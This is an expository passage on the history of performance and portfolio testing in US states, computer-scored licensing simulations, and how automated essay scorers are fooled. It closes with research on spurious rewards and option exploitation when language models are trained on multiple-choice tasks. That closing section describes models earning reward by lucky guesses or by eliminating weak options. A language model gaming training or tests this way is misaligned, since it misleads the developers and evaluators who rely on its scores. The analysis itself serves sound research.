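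Training seemed able to reduce some of the disagreement between raters. In 1993 Koretz and colleagues had raters score a few portfolios on the third day of a session and again on the fifth, without seeing their earlier marks. In grade 8, raters' totals correlated at 0.92 with their own earlier totals but at only 0.79 with other people's. Tiredness and carelessness would have lowered both correlations equally, so the raters seem to have had steady but differing ideas of good work, which training can bring closer together. The mathematics scores had already become more reliable after a year of tighter training. Richard Mills, the state's education commissioner, took this as proof that portfolios could be reliable if a state concentrated on the problem, according to Education Week (1993). The RAND researchers thought that the writing scores would not become much more reliable unless the state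 changed the programme fundamentally.

The seven criteria were also less distinct than they looked. In 1993, a fourth-grader's marks on two criteria correlated at 0.50 when the same rater gave both, but at 0.39 when a different rater gave each. Raters who liked a portfolio apparently tended to mark it higher on every criterion. Vermont had planned to report a separate result for each criterion so that schools would know what to work on, but it ended up reporting only totals. Stecher, in *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*, calls this a great blow to the programme's developers. The mathematics totals later became acceptably reliable, but the writing scores never did.

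Even with perfect agreement between raters, nobody would have known how much help pupils had received. In the 1993 survey, about 70% of fourth-grade teachers but only 39% of eighth-grade teachers prohibited help from parents and other outsiders. In roughly 17% of classrooms pupils did not revise their best pieces, and in another 15% they spent more than a full lesson revising each one. Only about a fifth of teachers required pupils to say what help they had received. Scoring more pupils can reduce rater error in a school's average, but it can't do the same for error caused by these classroom differences, because a teacher's rules on revision raise or lower the whole class's scores together.

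### What Vermont's teachers changed

The same survey asked mathematics teachers how their lessons compared with those they had taught before portfolios.

| Class time on | Grade 4: more | Grade 4: less | Grade 8: more | Grade 8: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about mathematics | 89% | 3% | 77% | 7% |
| Problem-solving techniques | 83% | 1% | 63% | 3% |
| Computation | 5% | 65% | 3% | 54% |
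| Other traditional mathematics topics | 5% | 63% | 3% | 56% |
| Subjects other than mathematics and writing | 9% | 44% | 20% | 9% |

This is the kind of washback the reformers had hoped for, with teachers spending more time on problem solving and explanation. But as in schools that drill for multiple-choice tests, that time came from other work, in this case computation and, in fourth grade, subjects other than mathematics and writing. Many teachers worried about this, and their most common complaint about the programme's effect on learning was that they had to cut back on basic skills.

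It is harder to say whether pupils learned more. Just over half of the teachers thought portfolios were helping their pupils learn mathematics better, 40% saw no difference, and 9% thought the effect was harmful. About half of the state's fourth-grade mathematics teachers and 41% of the eighth-grade ones answered the survey, and they were judging their own classes from memory. The principals' actions are more persuasive, because people don't usually extend a burdensome programme voluntarily if they think it is useless. By spring 1993, more than 70% of principals said their schools were using portfolios beyond the grades and subjects the state required, although almost all had been giving teachers time off from class for portfolio work.

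But the principals liked portfolios as a teaching tool, and 59% opposed using them to compare schools. One suggested that the state use a standardised test if it needed such a measure. A teacher complained that the state wanted portfolios "scored like a bubble test". RAND's own summary, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995), reports promising effects on instruction but little success in producing good data about pupils. Vermont still used portfolios in 2000, but its common tests had become more important.

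### Kentucky pays for results

Kentucky tied money to results on a similar kind of test. In 1990, after a court ordered the state to reform its schools, the legislature passed an education act that included a new testing programme, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). It combined some multiple-choice questions with written answers, essays, "performance events" that pupils began in groups, and portfolios in writing and mathematics. Classroom teachers scored the portfolios.

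The state sorted pupils into four levels, from Novice to Distinguished, and gave each school an index based mainly on these results. Schools that made large gains over a two-year cycle received cash. Schools that did badly and failed to improve had to accept help from an outside "Distinguished Educator".

In 1997 Kentucky reported higher scores in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools, according to White (1997) in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, surveyed teachers and principals across the state and found that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Many also said that KIRIS had encouraged better teaching, so test preparation and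 better teaching were apparently happening in the same schools.

In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron tried to measure how much of the improvement was real by checking gains on KIRIS against the state's scores on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but did not rise on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics gains in both fourth and eighth grade were roughly four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP.

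Kentucky's gap in fourth-grade reading was unusually large. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study of 26 states in which state test trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005, and a study of four states in the 1990s that found about the same gap over two years. Kentucky's gap was around nine times as large, on a test that consisted mostly of written answers.

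Part of the rise in scores may have a harmless explanation. Pupils who had never had to explain an answer in writing probably scored below their real ability the first time, and their scores became more accurate once they knew what the scorers wanted. Even so, the rise exaggerated how much they had learned, and Kentucky was paying schools for higher scores. Some of the improvement was real, though. Kentucky's fourth-graders did better on NAEP reading in 1998 than in 1994, and Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain remained after a researcher accounted for the pupils whom schools had left out of the national test.

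By then the programme was in political trouble. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, had rated it among the best in the country. FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program* expected opponents to try to abolish KIRIS at the next session of the legislature. Education Week (1998) reported that advisers told lawmakers early that year that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without changes to the system. Under their advice, teachers would have waited at least two more years for bonuses. Kentucky replaced KIRIS in 1998–99 with a redesigned test that kept the writing portfolios and dropped the mathematics ones.

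### California's veto and Maryland's week of tasks

The California Learning Assessment System (CLAS) lasted two years. On its reading test, pupils responded to literature in their own words, and on its mathematics test, they explained their reasoning. Researchers from ETS also tried portfolios with a sample of fourth- and eighth-graders, but the portfolios never became part of the regular test.

Conservative and religious groups objected to some of the reading passages and to questions that invited pupils to write about their feelings or family life. State officials withdrew stories by Alice Walker, which angered people who disagreed with the objections. Multiple-choice questions about a passage can also offend, but open questions require pupils to say what they think, and some parents did not believe the state should ask for that.

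To save money, the state scored only a sample of the papers from the California Learning Assessment System (CLAS), and some schools' published results were based on too few papers. A panel of statisticians led by Lee Cronbach found that some school scores were too imprecise to be useful. Governor Pete Wilson had wanted reliable results for each pupil, which CLAS did not yet provide, and in September 1994 he vetoed the bill that would have continued it.

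Maryland's programme survived much longer. The Maryland School Performance Assessment Program (MSPAP) tested pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8 for several hours over about a week, using only tasks that required them to produce answers. Tasks often crossed subjects, and some started with group work. Pupils might carry out an experiment together and then write individual explanations. Different pupils took different sets of tasks, so a school's average reflected far more of the curriculum than any one pupil could be tested on.

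Suzanne Lane, Carol Parke and Clement Stone studied how MSPAP affected teaching. Teachers reported that they were shifting their lessons toward the kinds of reasoning and explanation it tested, and differences in teaching partly explained differences in schools' MSPAP results. The second finding would be stronger with a different outcome measure, because a school that practises MSPAP-like tasks will tend to do well on MSPAP whether its pupils have become better at mathematics or only at the test. The first finding agrees with Vermont's survey, even though much more was at stake in Maryland.

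MSPAP was designed to measure school averages. This was its main technical strength, but it also became the reason the test could not continue. Parents got no dependable score for their own child. Some schools' results also swung oddly in 2001, which gave critics another argument. Maryland stopped using the test in 2002, just as federal law began to require results for individual pupils.

### Teaching to the rubric

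The reformers' case depended on the assumption that teachers could raise scores on a good task only by teaching the skill. Shepard doubted this in 1991. New York's Regents examination in geometry asked students to write out proofs, which is about as open-ended as mathematics tests usually get. Alan Schoenfeld had observed an award-winning teacher who had students memorise the steps of all 12 proofs that might come up, so they could reproduce a proof without understanding why it worked.

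Teachers could take a subtler shortcut with writing tests, because they soon learn what the state's rubric rewards. In *Writing to the Rubric* (1999), Linda Mabry argued that rubrics were standardising how schools taught writing as well as how they scored it. If a rubric rewards a clear main idea, three supporting details and a conclusion, a pupil can supply all of these and still write an essay that isn't worth reading. A pupil who writes something original may lose points for leaving one out. Mabry thought this was a holdover from standardised testing, because people who need all readers to give the same mark tend to write rubrics around features that are easy to agree on.

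Frederiksen and Collins had wanted pupils to know the scoring criteria because they thought aiming for them would improve the work. That depends on how well the criteria capture good writing. "Uses evidence to support the claim" is good advice for most essays. Readers can more reliably agree on whether an essay "has five paragraphs," but most essays don't benefit from that rule. The goals of reliable scoring and good teaching therefore push states toward different rubrics.

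Portfolios allow another kind of coaching. A teacher who reads a draft, suggests a stronger opening and hands it back for a third version is teaching writing in the way most writers would recommend, but is also raising the score of a piece that the state will treat as the pupil's own. In Vermont, where no money was involved, some teachers who commented on the survey complained that colleagues gave pupils chances to improve their work that they themselves would not allow. Kentucky asked teachers to score portfolios whose results counted toward their own school's bonus. Scores can drift upward in such a system without anyone cheating, because generous help and generous marking both look like good teaching.

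A performance test can also change lessons only superficially. Shepard cites a study which found that New York's hands-on science test for fourth-graders led teachers to use more hands-on tasks, but not to spend more time on science or plan their lessons around the state's syllabus. Most of the change may therefore have been in the activities that resembled the test.

### Why the states went back

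Low reliability did the most harm where people wanted a score for each child. Vermont's mathematics totals and Maryland's school averages were reliable enough for some judgements about schools, but a reliable score for one child takes many hours of testing because a pupil's performance varies so much from task to task.

Testing only a sample of pupils was a cheaper solution. Shepard reports that NAEP's fourth-grade mathematics test cost $138 per pupil tested. At that price, a state with 50,000 fourth-graders would pay $345,000 to test 2,500 of them and $6.9 million to test them all, in one subject and one grade. The second figure is too high, because some of the cost doesn't depend on the number of pupils. Officials who only wanted to know how schools were doing could afford a better test by giving it to fewer children.

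The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, ended that option. It required every pupil to take reading and mathematics tests every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, plus three science tests, which raised the number of required tests from 6 to 17. States also needed scores quickly, because the results would give some parents the right to move their child to another school. Pecheone, Kahl and colleagues (2010), in *Through a Looking Glass*, attribute many states' almost exclusive reliance on multiple choice to the expense of testing so many grades and the short turnaround. They add that federal officials had already begun enforcing earlier testing rules more strictly in the late 1990s.

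In *Title I* (2003), the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated what states would spend on the required tests from 2002 to 2008 under three assumptions about question format.

| Assumption | Estimated spending by all states |
|---|---|
| Every state uses only multiple choice | $1.9 billion |
| Every state keeps its current mix of questions | $3.9 billion |
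| Every state combines multiple choice with a few written answers | $5.3 billion |

Nearly all of the difference comes from paying people to read the answers. The law set a benchmark of $2.34 billion in federal money for testing between 2002 and 2007, which was more than the multiple-choice tests would have cost but less than half the cost of the mixed tests. Even the most expensive option in the table was far more modest than what Vermont or Maryland had tried, since it assumed only a limited number of written questions, such as an essay. For comparison, Lawrence Picus, who studied the economics of these programmes, estimated that KIRIS cost between $120 million and $254 million in 1995–96 alone.

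GAO based the estimates on spending in seven states and left out costs to local school districts, including the hours teachers spent scoring or preparing. The Department of Education disputed the method. Other estimates at the time ranged from $2.1 billion to $7 billion, which suggests that the exact totals are unreliable, but hand scoring was plainly expensive.

*States Eyeing Expense of Hand-Scored Tests in Light of NCLB Rules* (Archer, 2005) reports that hundreds of trained scorers in Connecticut spent about a month each year scoring pupils' written answers. When federal officials suggested multiple choice, the state resisted, and its education commissioner replied that it "would have us dumbing down our tests". Other states cut tests in some subjects instead of changing the format. Ohio suspended its social studies tests in two grades and its writing tests in two others, saving $8.2 million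 over two years.

The retreat was also less complete than people sometimes suggest. Education Week (2009) reports that when GAO asked states in 2009 whether they had used more multiple choice since the law passed, 10 of the 47 that answered said they had in reading and 11 in mathematics. Most states never had a test like Maryland's to give up. The law did more to end the most ambitious programmes and discourage new ones than to change the ordinary state test.

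The law was only partly to blame. California's governor had stopped CLAS more than seven years earlier, and Kentucky had redesigned KIRIS by 1998. Both programmes fell because they already had political enemies and their scores were open to attack. Vermont's portfolios had less reliable scores than most but lasted longer, perhaps because little depended on them.

### A second attempt

By 2010 a few states still included substantial written or practical work in their assessment systems. Pecheone and colleagues describe a test shared by New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Vermont that included essays and a science inquiry task, which the states could afford because they split the development costs. In New York, 27 secondary schools had permission to replace the Regents exams with a graduation portfolio containing a scientific investigation, a history research paper and other work. Little of this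 kind of work remained elsewhere. In Kentucky, for example, 6% of the questions on the tenth-grade reading test required a written answer, and the state was phasing out its writing portfolio.

The federal government applied the idea of sharing costs on a much larger scale. In 2010 it gave more than $300 million to two groups of states to develop shared tests for the new Common Core standards in English and mathematics. The groups were the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) and the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, and most states joined at least one. Both promised to measure reasoning and research skills that ordinary state tests missed, and both gave their first full tests in spring 2015.

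The tests were a compromise between what reformers had wanted in 1990 and what annual testing required. Smarter Balanced used a computer test that adjusted its difficulty to the pupil, followed by a longer performance task in each subject. In English, for example, pupils might read several sources on a topic, answer questions about them and write an essay using the evidence. Every pupil in a grade faced comparable tasks under similar conditions, which avoided Vermont's problem of some pupils getting more help than others. But with only one long task per subject, most of a pupil's score had to come from shorter questions.

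At first, PARCC gave its performance tasks weeks before a separate end-of-year test, and the two together took many pupils eight hours or more. Parents and teachers complained about the time, some families refused to let their children take part, and opponents of the Common Core attacked the tests along with the standards. PARCC merged the two sittings and cut about 90 minutes from the second year's test. States left anyway, and within a few years the consortium had broken up, although some former members kept using its questions. Smarter Balanced also lost members but survived, and California was still giving its performance tasks in spring 2025.

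Splitting the cost among states had made written tasks affordable, but it also exposed them to the politics of dozens of states at once. It did not reduce the time pupils spend on the tasks, which is hard to cut without making the scores less reliable or the tasks less like real work.

The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, kept the yearly tests in grades 3 to 8. It lets states deliver part of a test as portfolios, projects or extended performance tasks, and it created a scheme to pilot new kinds of assessment. New Hampshire had already won permission in 2015 for a few districts to use shared classroom tasks in place of the state test in some grades. Few states followed, because a new system still had to give every pupil a result each year that states could compare with results from the old one.

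States have more freedom over graduation requirements, because federal law doesn't require students to pass a test to get a diploma. In November 2024, New York's education department proposed that students no longer have to pass Regents exams to graduate, starting in the 2027–28 school year. They could show what they know in other ways, including performance assessments. The state would still give the exams that federal law requires.

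## Can simulations and written answers be scored by machine?

Most of the extra money that states spend on written tests goes to the people who score the answers, so a computer that could score them would make these tests much cheaper. Klein (2008) compared machine and human scores on essays and on a 90-minute critical-thinking task, and suggested that with machine scoring, colleges could use such tests for placement and for programmes that recognise what students can do rather than time spent in class.

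Computers already score essays and simulated work, such as treating a patient. Their scores often match an expert's about as well as a second expert's would, as long as candidates are trying to do the task well, but the match can be much worse when candidates tailor their work to the scoring software.

### Treating a patient on a computer

Graduates with an MD must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the United States. In 2013 the last step took two days and had 480 multiple-choice questions and 12 simulated patients. Brian Clauser led the project that developed automated scoring for the simulations. He, Melissa Margolis and Jerome Clauser describe the simulations in *Technology and Testing* (Drasgow, 2016), a book on computers in assessment.

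One practice case in USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations* concerns a 65-year-old man who arrives by ambulance with sudden, sharp pain in the right side of his chest and great difficulty breathing. The candidate sees his vital signs and history but no list of options, and can examine parts of the body, type orders, move the patient to another part of the hospital or advance a simulated clock. The software recognises nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300 tests and treatments. Typing "xra" brings up the orders that begin with those letters, which helps with spelling, but the candidate must still decide what to order.

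A chest examination reveals no breath sounds and a windpipe pushed to one side. These are signs of a tension pneumothorax, in which air leaks out of a lung and builds up in the chest. The candidate should immediately order a needle to release the air, then a chest tube to re-expand the lung. Test results and the effects of treatment appear only as the simulated clock advances, and delay can kill the patient.

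| Order | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Needle to release the air, straight away | Raises it |
| Chest X-ray after the tube is in | Raises it |
| Chest X-ray before the patient is stable | Lowers it |
| Admission to a ward before treatment | Lowers it |
| Painkillers or a blood count | None |

The same X-ray can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on when the candidate orders it. Ordering everything is a bad strategy because needless tests that carry some risk lose points, and in some cases the best course is to do very little.

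The computer scores the candidate's actions rather than the patient's outcome. A candidate who never rules out a dangerous alternative diagnosis will lose points even if the patient recovers. Until 2019, candidates typed in a final diagnosis at the end of each case, but ECFMG's *Final Diagnosis Screen Removed from USMLE Step 3 CCS Cases* (2018) explains that it had never counted towards the score.

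### Expert rules and regression weights

Clauser, Margolis and their colleagues have compared two ways of turning the record of a candidate's orders into a score.

The first is regression. Experts read the records of a sample of candidates and rate each one. Analysts then describe every record with a few numbers, such as how many helpful and how many risky actions it contains, and find the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

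predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is one of the numbers and each *b* is its weight. Suppose the formula for one case is 2 + 0.8 × (helpful actions) − 1.0 × (risky actions). A candidate with five helpful actions and one risky one gets 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The simplest models had only six or seven variables. The experts don't have to explain their ratings, which helps because they often find that hard.

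In the second method, experts write down their reasoning as rules. For example, a candidate who doesn't order a chest X-ray within four hours might get no more than 3 points. Other doctors can read a rule like this and object to it, which is harder to do with a regression weight of 0.8.

In a 1997 comparison, regression-based scores generally correlated more highly with experts' ratings than rule-based scores did. They also tended to predict a judge's ratings slightly better than another judge could. By 2010 rule-based scoring had caught up, perhaps because the researchers had become better at getting experts to explain their reasoning.

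But experts' rules depend on which experts write them. When separate panels wrote rules for the same cases, the resulting scores correlated only moderately, while an earlier study had found that regression scores based on separate panels agreed closely. One likely reason is that regression scores are weighted sums, which tend to rank people similarly as long as every action counts in the same direction. With rules, a candidate's scores can differ by several points if only one panel includes a rule that caps the score at 3.

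The USMLE nevertheless switched from regression-based to rule-based scoring. That seems reasonable for a licensing exam, since a doctor who fails can at least be told that the score reflects criteria that other doctors chose and can defend. The findings on separate panels suggest that more than one panel should check those criteria.

### What four hours of simulation adds

The simulations took four hours, or nearly 30% of the testing time. If reliability were all that mattered, multiple-choice questions would have been a better use of those hours. A 2003 study, cited in Drasgow's book, found that multiple-choice questions gave more than twice as much information per minute as more elaborate computer-based questions.

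On a very long test, though, another hour of multiple choice adds little reliability. If 480 questions have a reliability of 0.90, another 120 would raise it only to about 0.92. Clauser, Margolis and David Swanson found that a test this long could usefully give substantial time to simulations, but that a much shorter test could not. Simulations are useful to a licensing board if they measure something the questions miss, such as whether a doctor who knows the treatment for a collapsed lung will order it before sending the patient for a scan.

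There is less evidence that the simulations predict how doctors treat real patients. Clauser and his co-authors complain that test developers often rely on a simulation's resemblance to real work instead of checking whether it predicts performance. They also found that candidates' scores rose over the first few cases of the day. The cases were in random order, so the later ones weren't easier, and medical skill doesn't improve noticeably in an hour, so the candidates were presumably getting used to the software.

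USMLE warns that people who don't practise with the software are likely to be at a disadvantage. Blueprint Prep's *Cracking the CCS Cases*, a test-preparation guide, says success depends mainly on mastering the software and "the fine points of the scoring system". The company has an interest in saying so, but the rise in scores during the day suggests it is partly right.

### Architects, accountants and nurses

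The architects' licensing exam used to be more ambitious. In 2013, candidates spent about half of its 28 hours on 11 design problems, called vignettes. They used simple drawing software to design, for example, a firehouse for a small town. The computer checked a design's layout, such as whether children could get easily from a school's cafeteria to the playground, and whether the design worked, such as whether rainwater drained away from the building. It rated each feature as acceptable, intermediate or unacceptable, then combined the ratings so that critical features could outweigh small mistakes.

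The architects' registration council introduced a new version of the exam without the vignettes in November 2016 and withdrew the old version in 2018. Candidates had long complained that the drawing software was clumsy and unlike anything architects used. They now study drawings and building codes, then answer multiple-choice questions, type in numbers or click on the right part of a plan. The new questions are easier to write and score, but candidates no longer have to come up with a design.

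Accounting candidates are still tested on a version of their real work. In a task-based simulation, a candidate might fill in a spreadsheet to correct a company's accounts. For each cell, experts specify which numbers, words or formulas are acceptable and how far a number may be off. The scoring program can also calculate the right answer for one cell from what the candidate entered in another, so that an early mistake doesn't make the later answers wrong too. Since a redesign in January 2024, these simulations have counted for 40% to 50% of the score in each section of the exam. The redesign dropped two less constrained tasks: searching the professional literature for the rule that applies, and writing short business memos, most of which a computer had scored.

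Nursing has moved in the other direction, but not as far as medicine. The Next Generation NCLEX, the American nursing licence exam since April 2023, includes case studies with six questions each. The questions follow the steps of a nurse's reasoning, from noticing which symptoms matter to judging whether the treatment worked. Candidates tick boxes, highlight text or pick from menus, and their choices don't change what happens to the patient. Some questions add a point for each right choice and subtract one for each wrong choice, with a minimum score of zero. If five of eight symptoms matter, a candidate who ticks four of those and one other gets 3 points, while one who ticks all eight gets 2.

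The doctors' exam is the only one of the four in which a candidate can change the course of events. Few others have copied it, probably in part because each case and its scoring rules take many hours of expert work. General rules that would cover many cases produce scores that match experts' judgments less well. USMLE (2024) was still investing in the format, with a trial of new simulation software.

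### How a computer marks an essay

Ellis Page, a former English teacher, developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s. He reasoned that a computer could not observe qualities such as fluency, but could measure things that tend to go with them, such as the number of words. He called the qualities "trins", for intrinsic, and the measures "proxes", for approximations.

Most later programs follow the same steps. People score a large sample of essays. The program measures features of each essay, such as its length, grammatical errors and use of uncommon words, and regression finds the weights that best predict the human scores. The program applies these weights to new essays. Some recent systems replace the chosen features with a language model, which converts the text into a long list of numbers. Developers train these systems on scored essays until the scores they produce are close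 to the human scores.

ETS uses a program called e-rater to help score writing on the GRE. The test now has only the Issue essay, in which students argue for a position. Until September 2023 it also had an Argument essay, in which they criticised someone else's reasoning. Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang collect the research on e-rater in another chapter of Drasgow's book. The first two rows below come from a 2012 study of ordinary GRE essays. The third comes from a 2001 experiment in which people wrote essays to mislead an early version of the program.

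| Essays | Correlation between two human readers | Correlation between e-rater and one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Argument | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Written to mislead e-rater | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

On ordinary Issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated with a reader's at 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.74 between two readers. The comparison favors the program, because a second reader's moods and quirks lower the correlation, while a program applies the same weights every time. A program that perfectly predicted the average score of a very large group of readers would correlate at √0.74, or 0.86, with any one of them. If the readers' errors are independent, e-rater's 0.79 implies a correlation of about 0.92 with that average (0.79/0.86), which is high but still leaves room for essays that the program consistently gets wrong.

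E-rater's scores also relate to other measures much as human scores do. For Issue essays, both correlated at 0.51 with GRE verbal scores. But researchers who compared e-rater's features with the scoring rubric found that the features covered only part of it, mostly basic writing skills. Human readers are supposed to reward a well-supported argument, while e-rater gives higher scores to the sort of prose that usually comes with one.

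### Essays written to mislead the program

In the 2001 experiment, Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS invited 27 writing experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. One contributor wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got the top score. Human readers still agreed with each other about the experts' essays, as the table shows, but e-rater scored well-phrased essays with little content much higher than the readers did.

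Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, argued this publicly. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks, and e-rater gave some of them the highest score on a GRE practice service.

ETS pointed out that a human also reads each GRE essay, and that a second person reads it if the first reader's score and e-rater's differ by too much. ETS researchers later built a filter to detect BABEL's essays. When Perelman published advice on how to please e-rater, ETS officials said that most students would find it too complicated to follow, and that those who could follow it were showing the kind of thinking that deserved a high score.

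The first reply is a good one for the GRE, but it is also an admission that the program should not work alone. The filter is less reassuring. A student who pads a real essay doesn't write like BABEL, so the filter may miss the padding. The last reply is the weakest, because repeating or memorising a paragraph takes no skill.

Memorising may already have affected real scores. In a 2012 study, Brent Bridgeman and colleagues found that e-rater scored Issue essays from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did, compared with 0.12 for essays from Taiwan. They suspected that preparation courses in China taught students to memorise long passages that would fit almost any topic. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't observe the courses' effects directly. Human readers also agreed with each other less than usual on essays from China, but that wouldn't by itself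 make e-rater's average so much higher.

### Language models and state tests

A language model can also score essays without training on human scores, by following a rubric in its instructions. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS tried this in 2024 with GPT-4o and more than 13,000 essays by American pupils. On a six-point scale, human raters gave the essays an average of 3.7 and the model gave them 2.8. The gap was about 0.9 points for most groups of pupils but 1.1 for Asian Americans. A testing programme could correct the overall harshness by adding a constant to every score, but the difference between groups would remain.

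Another 2024 study, led by Tamara Tate at the University of California, Irvine, found that ChatGPT's scores were within one point of a person's for 76% to 89% of essays, depending on the set. This is a loose standard, because a program that gave every essay a middling score would often be within one point too. The models in both studies are far behind current ones, which may well score better, but anyone using a newer model would still have to check it on their own pupils' essays.

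States have mostly used scoring systems trained on human scores. Texas redesigned its tests in 2023 after a law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points, and pupils now write several times as many answers. To afford this, the state began using a computer to score most of the answers, with people rescoring about a quarter. Officials expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. The best argument for automated scoring is that it helped Texas move away from multiple choice.

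Automated scoring also led to disputes. In 2024 the Dallas school district asked for about 4,600 tests to be rescored, and roughly 2,000 scores went up. The district chose tests whose scores looked too low, so the computer's error rate across all pupils must have been much lower than in this group. In Massachusetts, a fault in the automated system gave about 1,400 essays the wrong scores in 2025. It was discovered after a teacher read her pupils' essays and noticed that the scores made no sense. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every school, unlike a tired human reader, whose mistakes are scattered.

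### Predicting a score and checking the work

Suppose a program predicts essay scores from length alone, using the formula score = 1 + words/150. An essay of 300 words gets 3 and one of 600 words gets 5. In a class where the better writers also write more, these predictions could match teachers' scores quite closely. Then a pupil learns the formula, writes 300 words and pastes them in a second time. The program gives the essay 5, but a teacher would still give it 3 at most. The original comparison with teachers' scores couldn't have revealed this problem, because it used essays written before pupils knew the formula. A trial of a state test before its results count has the same limitation.

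Real programs use many features, and their developers can block the crudest tricks. But studies from 2013 found that lengthening an answer, copying words from the question or adding unrelated academic vocabulary could raise some programs' scores. The studies didn't measure how often students do these things. Teachers may also adjust their lessons. A writing teacher who normally tells pupils to cut needless words will hesitate if the scoring program rewards length.

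The medical simulation is less exposed to this problem because its computer checks many of the things that experts want. A candidate who releases the trapped air quickly because it earns points has still treated the patient correctly. Whether the points come from rules or regression matters less than what earns them, so a regression based on timely treatment would be fairly safe, unlike a rule that rewarded long essays.

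Checking for what experts want can also fail if the check leaves some of it out. In another part of the licensing exam, a part that USMLE ended in 2021, candidates interviewed actors playing patients and got a point for each important fact they asked about. Experts wanted doctors to ask those questions, but candidates began memorising lists and asking as many questions as time allowed, instead of using each answer to decide what to ask next. The examiners dropped the checklist of facts and scored the notes candidates wrote afterwards, since these showed whether candidates knew which facts mattered.

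Scoring rules can affect how people answer such tests. When Clauser and a colleague asked people to try out a simulation of writing hospital admission orders, several said they could do it but would first need to know how it was scored. They would base their orders on the scoring rather than on what they would do in a hospital.

Human readers can catch some of the essays that a program scores too high, if they see them. Rereading only the essays that the program scores with low confidence won't be enough, because it may score a padded essay with high confidence. Checking a random sample works better, but if people reread a tenth of the essays, about nine in ten of the padded ones will keep their scores.

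## What happens when language models are trained on multiple-choice versions of tasks?

Language models can learn from multiple-choice questions, and some of what they learn carries over to tasks without options. But a model can also earn rewards by guessing or by ruling out implausible options, and in one careful experiment, training on multiple choice alone improved little besides multiple-choice scores. The experiments below trained open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading commercial models are far more capable, and their developers disclose little about the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much they rely on tasks converted to multiple choice or whether the same problems appear.

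### Rewards for lucky answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, but the program usually checks only the answer. With multiple choice, flawed reasoning will sometimes end at the right option anyway. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call the result a spurious reward. Its probability is

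P(spurious reward) = P(right option | flawed reasoning) × P(flawed reasoning)

They assume that a model whose reasoning has failed sometimes guesses at random and sometimes leans towards the right option for another reason, for example because the other options are obviously wrong:

P(right option | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is how often the model picks the right option when it isn't guessing.

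Suppose a model reasons correctly in 40% of its attempts, always picks the right option when it does, and otherwise guesses at random (so λ is 1). With four options, it guesses correctly in 60%/4 = 15% of all attempts. It therefore earns a reward in 55% of attempts, and 15/55, or 27%, of those rewards are for lucky guesses.

| Options | Attempts rewarded for sound reasoning | Attempts rewarded for a lucky guess | Share of rewards due to luck |
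|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| 4 | 40% | 15% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 13% |

The training algorithm gives a lucky guess the same credit as a right answer reached by sound reasoning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the model attempts each question eight times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose three attempts reach the right answer by sound reasoning, one by a lucky guess, and four fail. Each of the four right answers earns a reward of 1, which is 4/7 above the others' average of 3/7. Training then makes the reasoning in all four more likely, including the reasoning that led to the lucky guess.

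With four options, sound reasoning earns a reward every time in this example, and pure guessing earns one a quarter of the time. Over many questions, training therefore favours sound reasoning, though less strongly than it would if guesses always failed.

Elimination is a bigger danger. If weak wrong options let a model find the answer by elimination 90% of the time, but working the problem out properly succeeds only 80% of the time, training will favour elimination. Adding options doesn't necessarily help. If there are ten options, and half of a model's badly reasoned answers are guesses while the other half use elimination with 90% success, then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5/10, or 50%, of those answers will be right, the same rate as guessing between two options.

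Guo and colleagues measured spurious rewards by having a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judge the reasoning in a sample of answers, and people then checked its judgements. Going from two options to ten reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. If the models had only guessed, and had reasoned badly equally often in both versions, the rate should have fallen to about 5%. Eliminating wrong options may explain some of the difference.

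### How much the options give away

Models certainly can use the options to find answers that they would otherwise miss. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with and without options. They define exploitation as the advantage that remains after allowing for guesses:

exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/*k*) − accuracy without options × (*k* − 1)/*k*

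where *k* is the number of options. If a model gets 90% of four-option questions right with the options and 60% without them, the raw gap is 30 points. Guessing on the 40% it can't answer would earn 10 of those points, and the formula counts the other 20 as exploitation.

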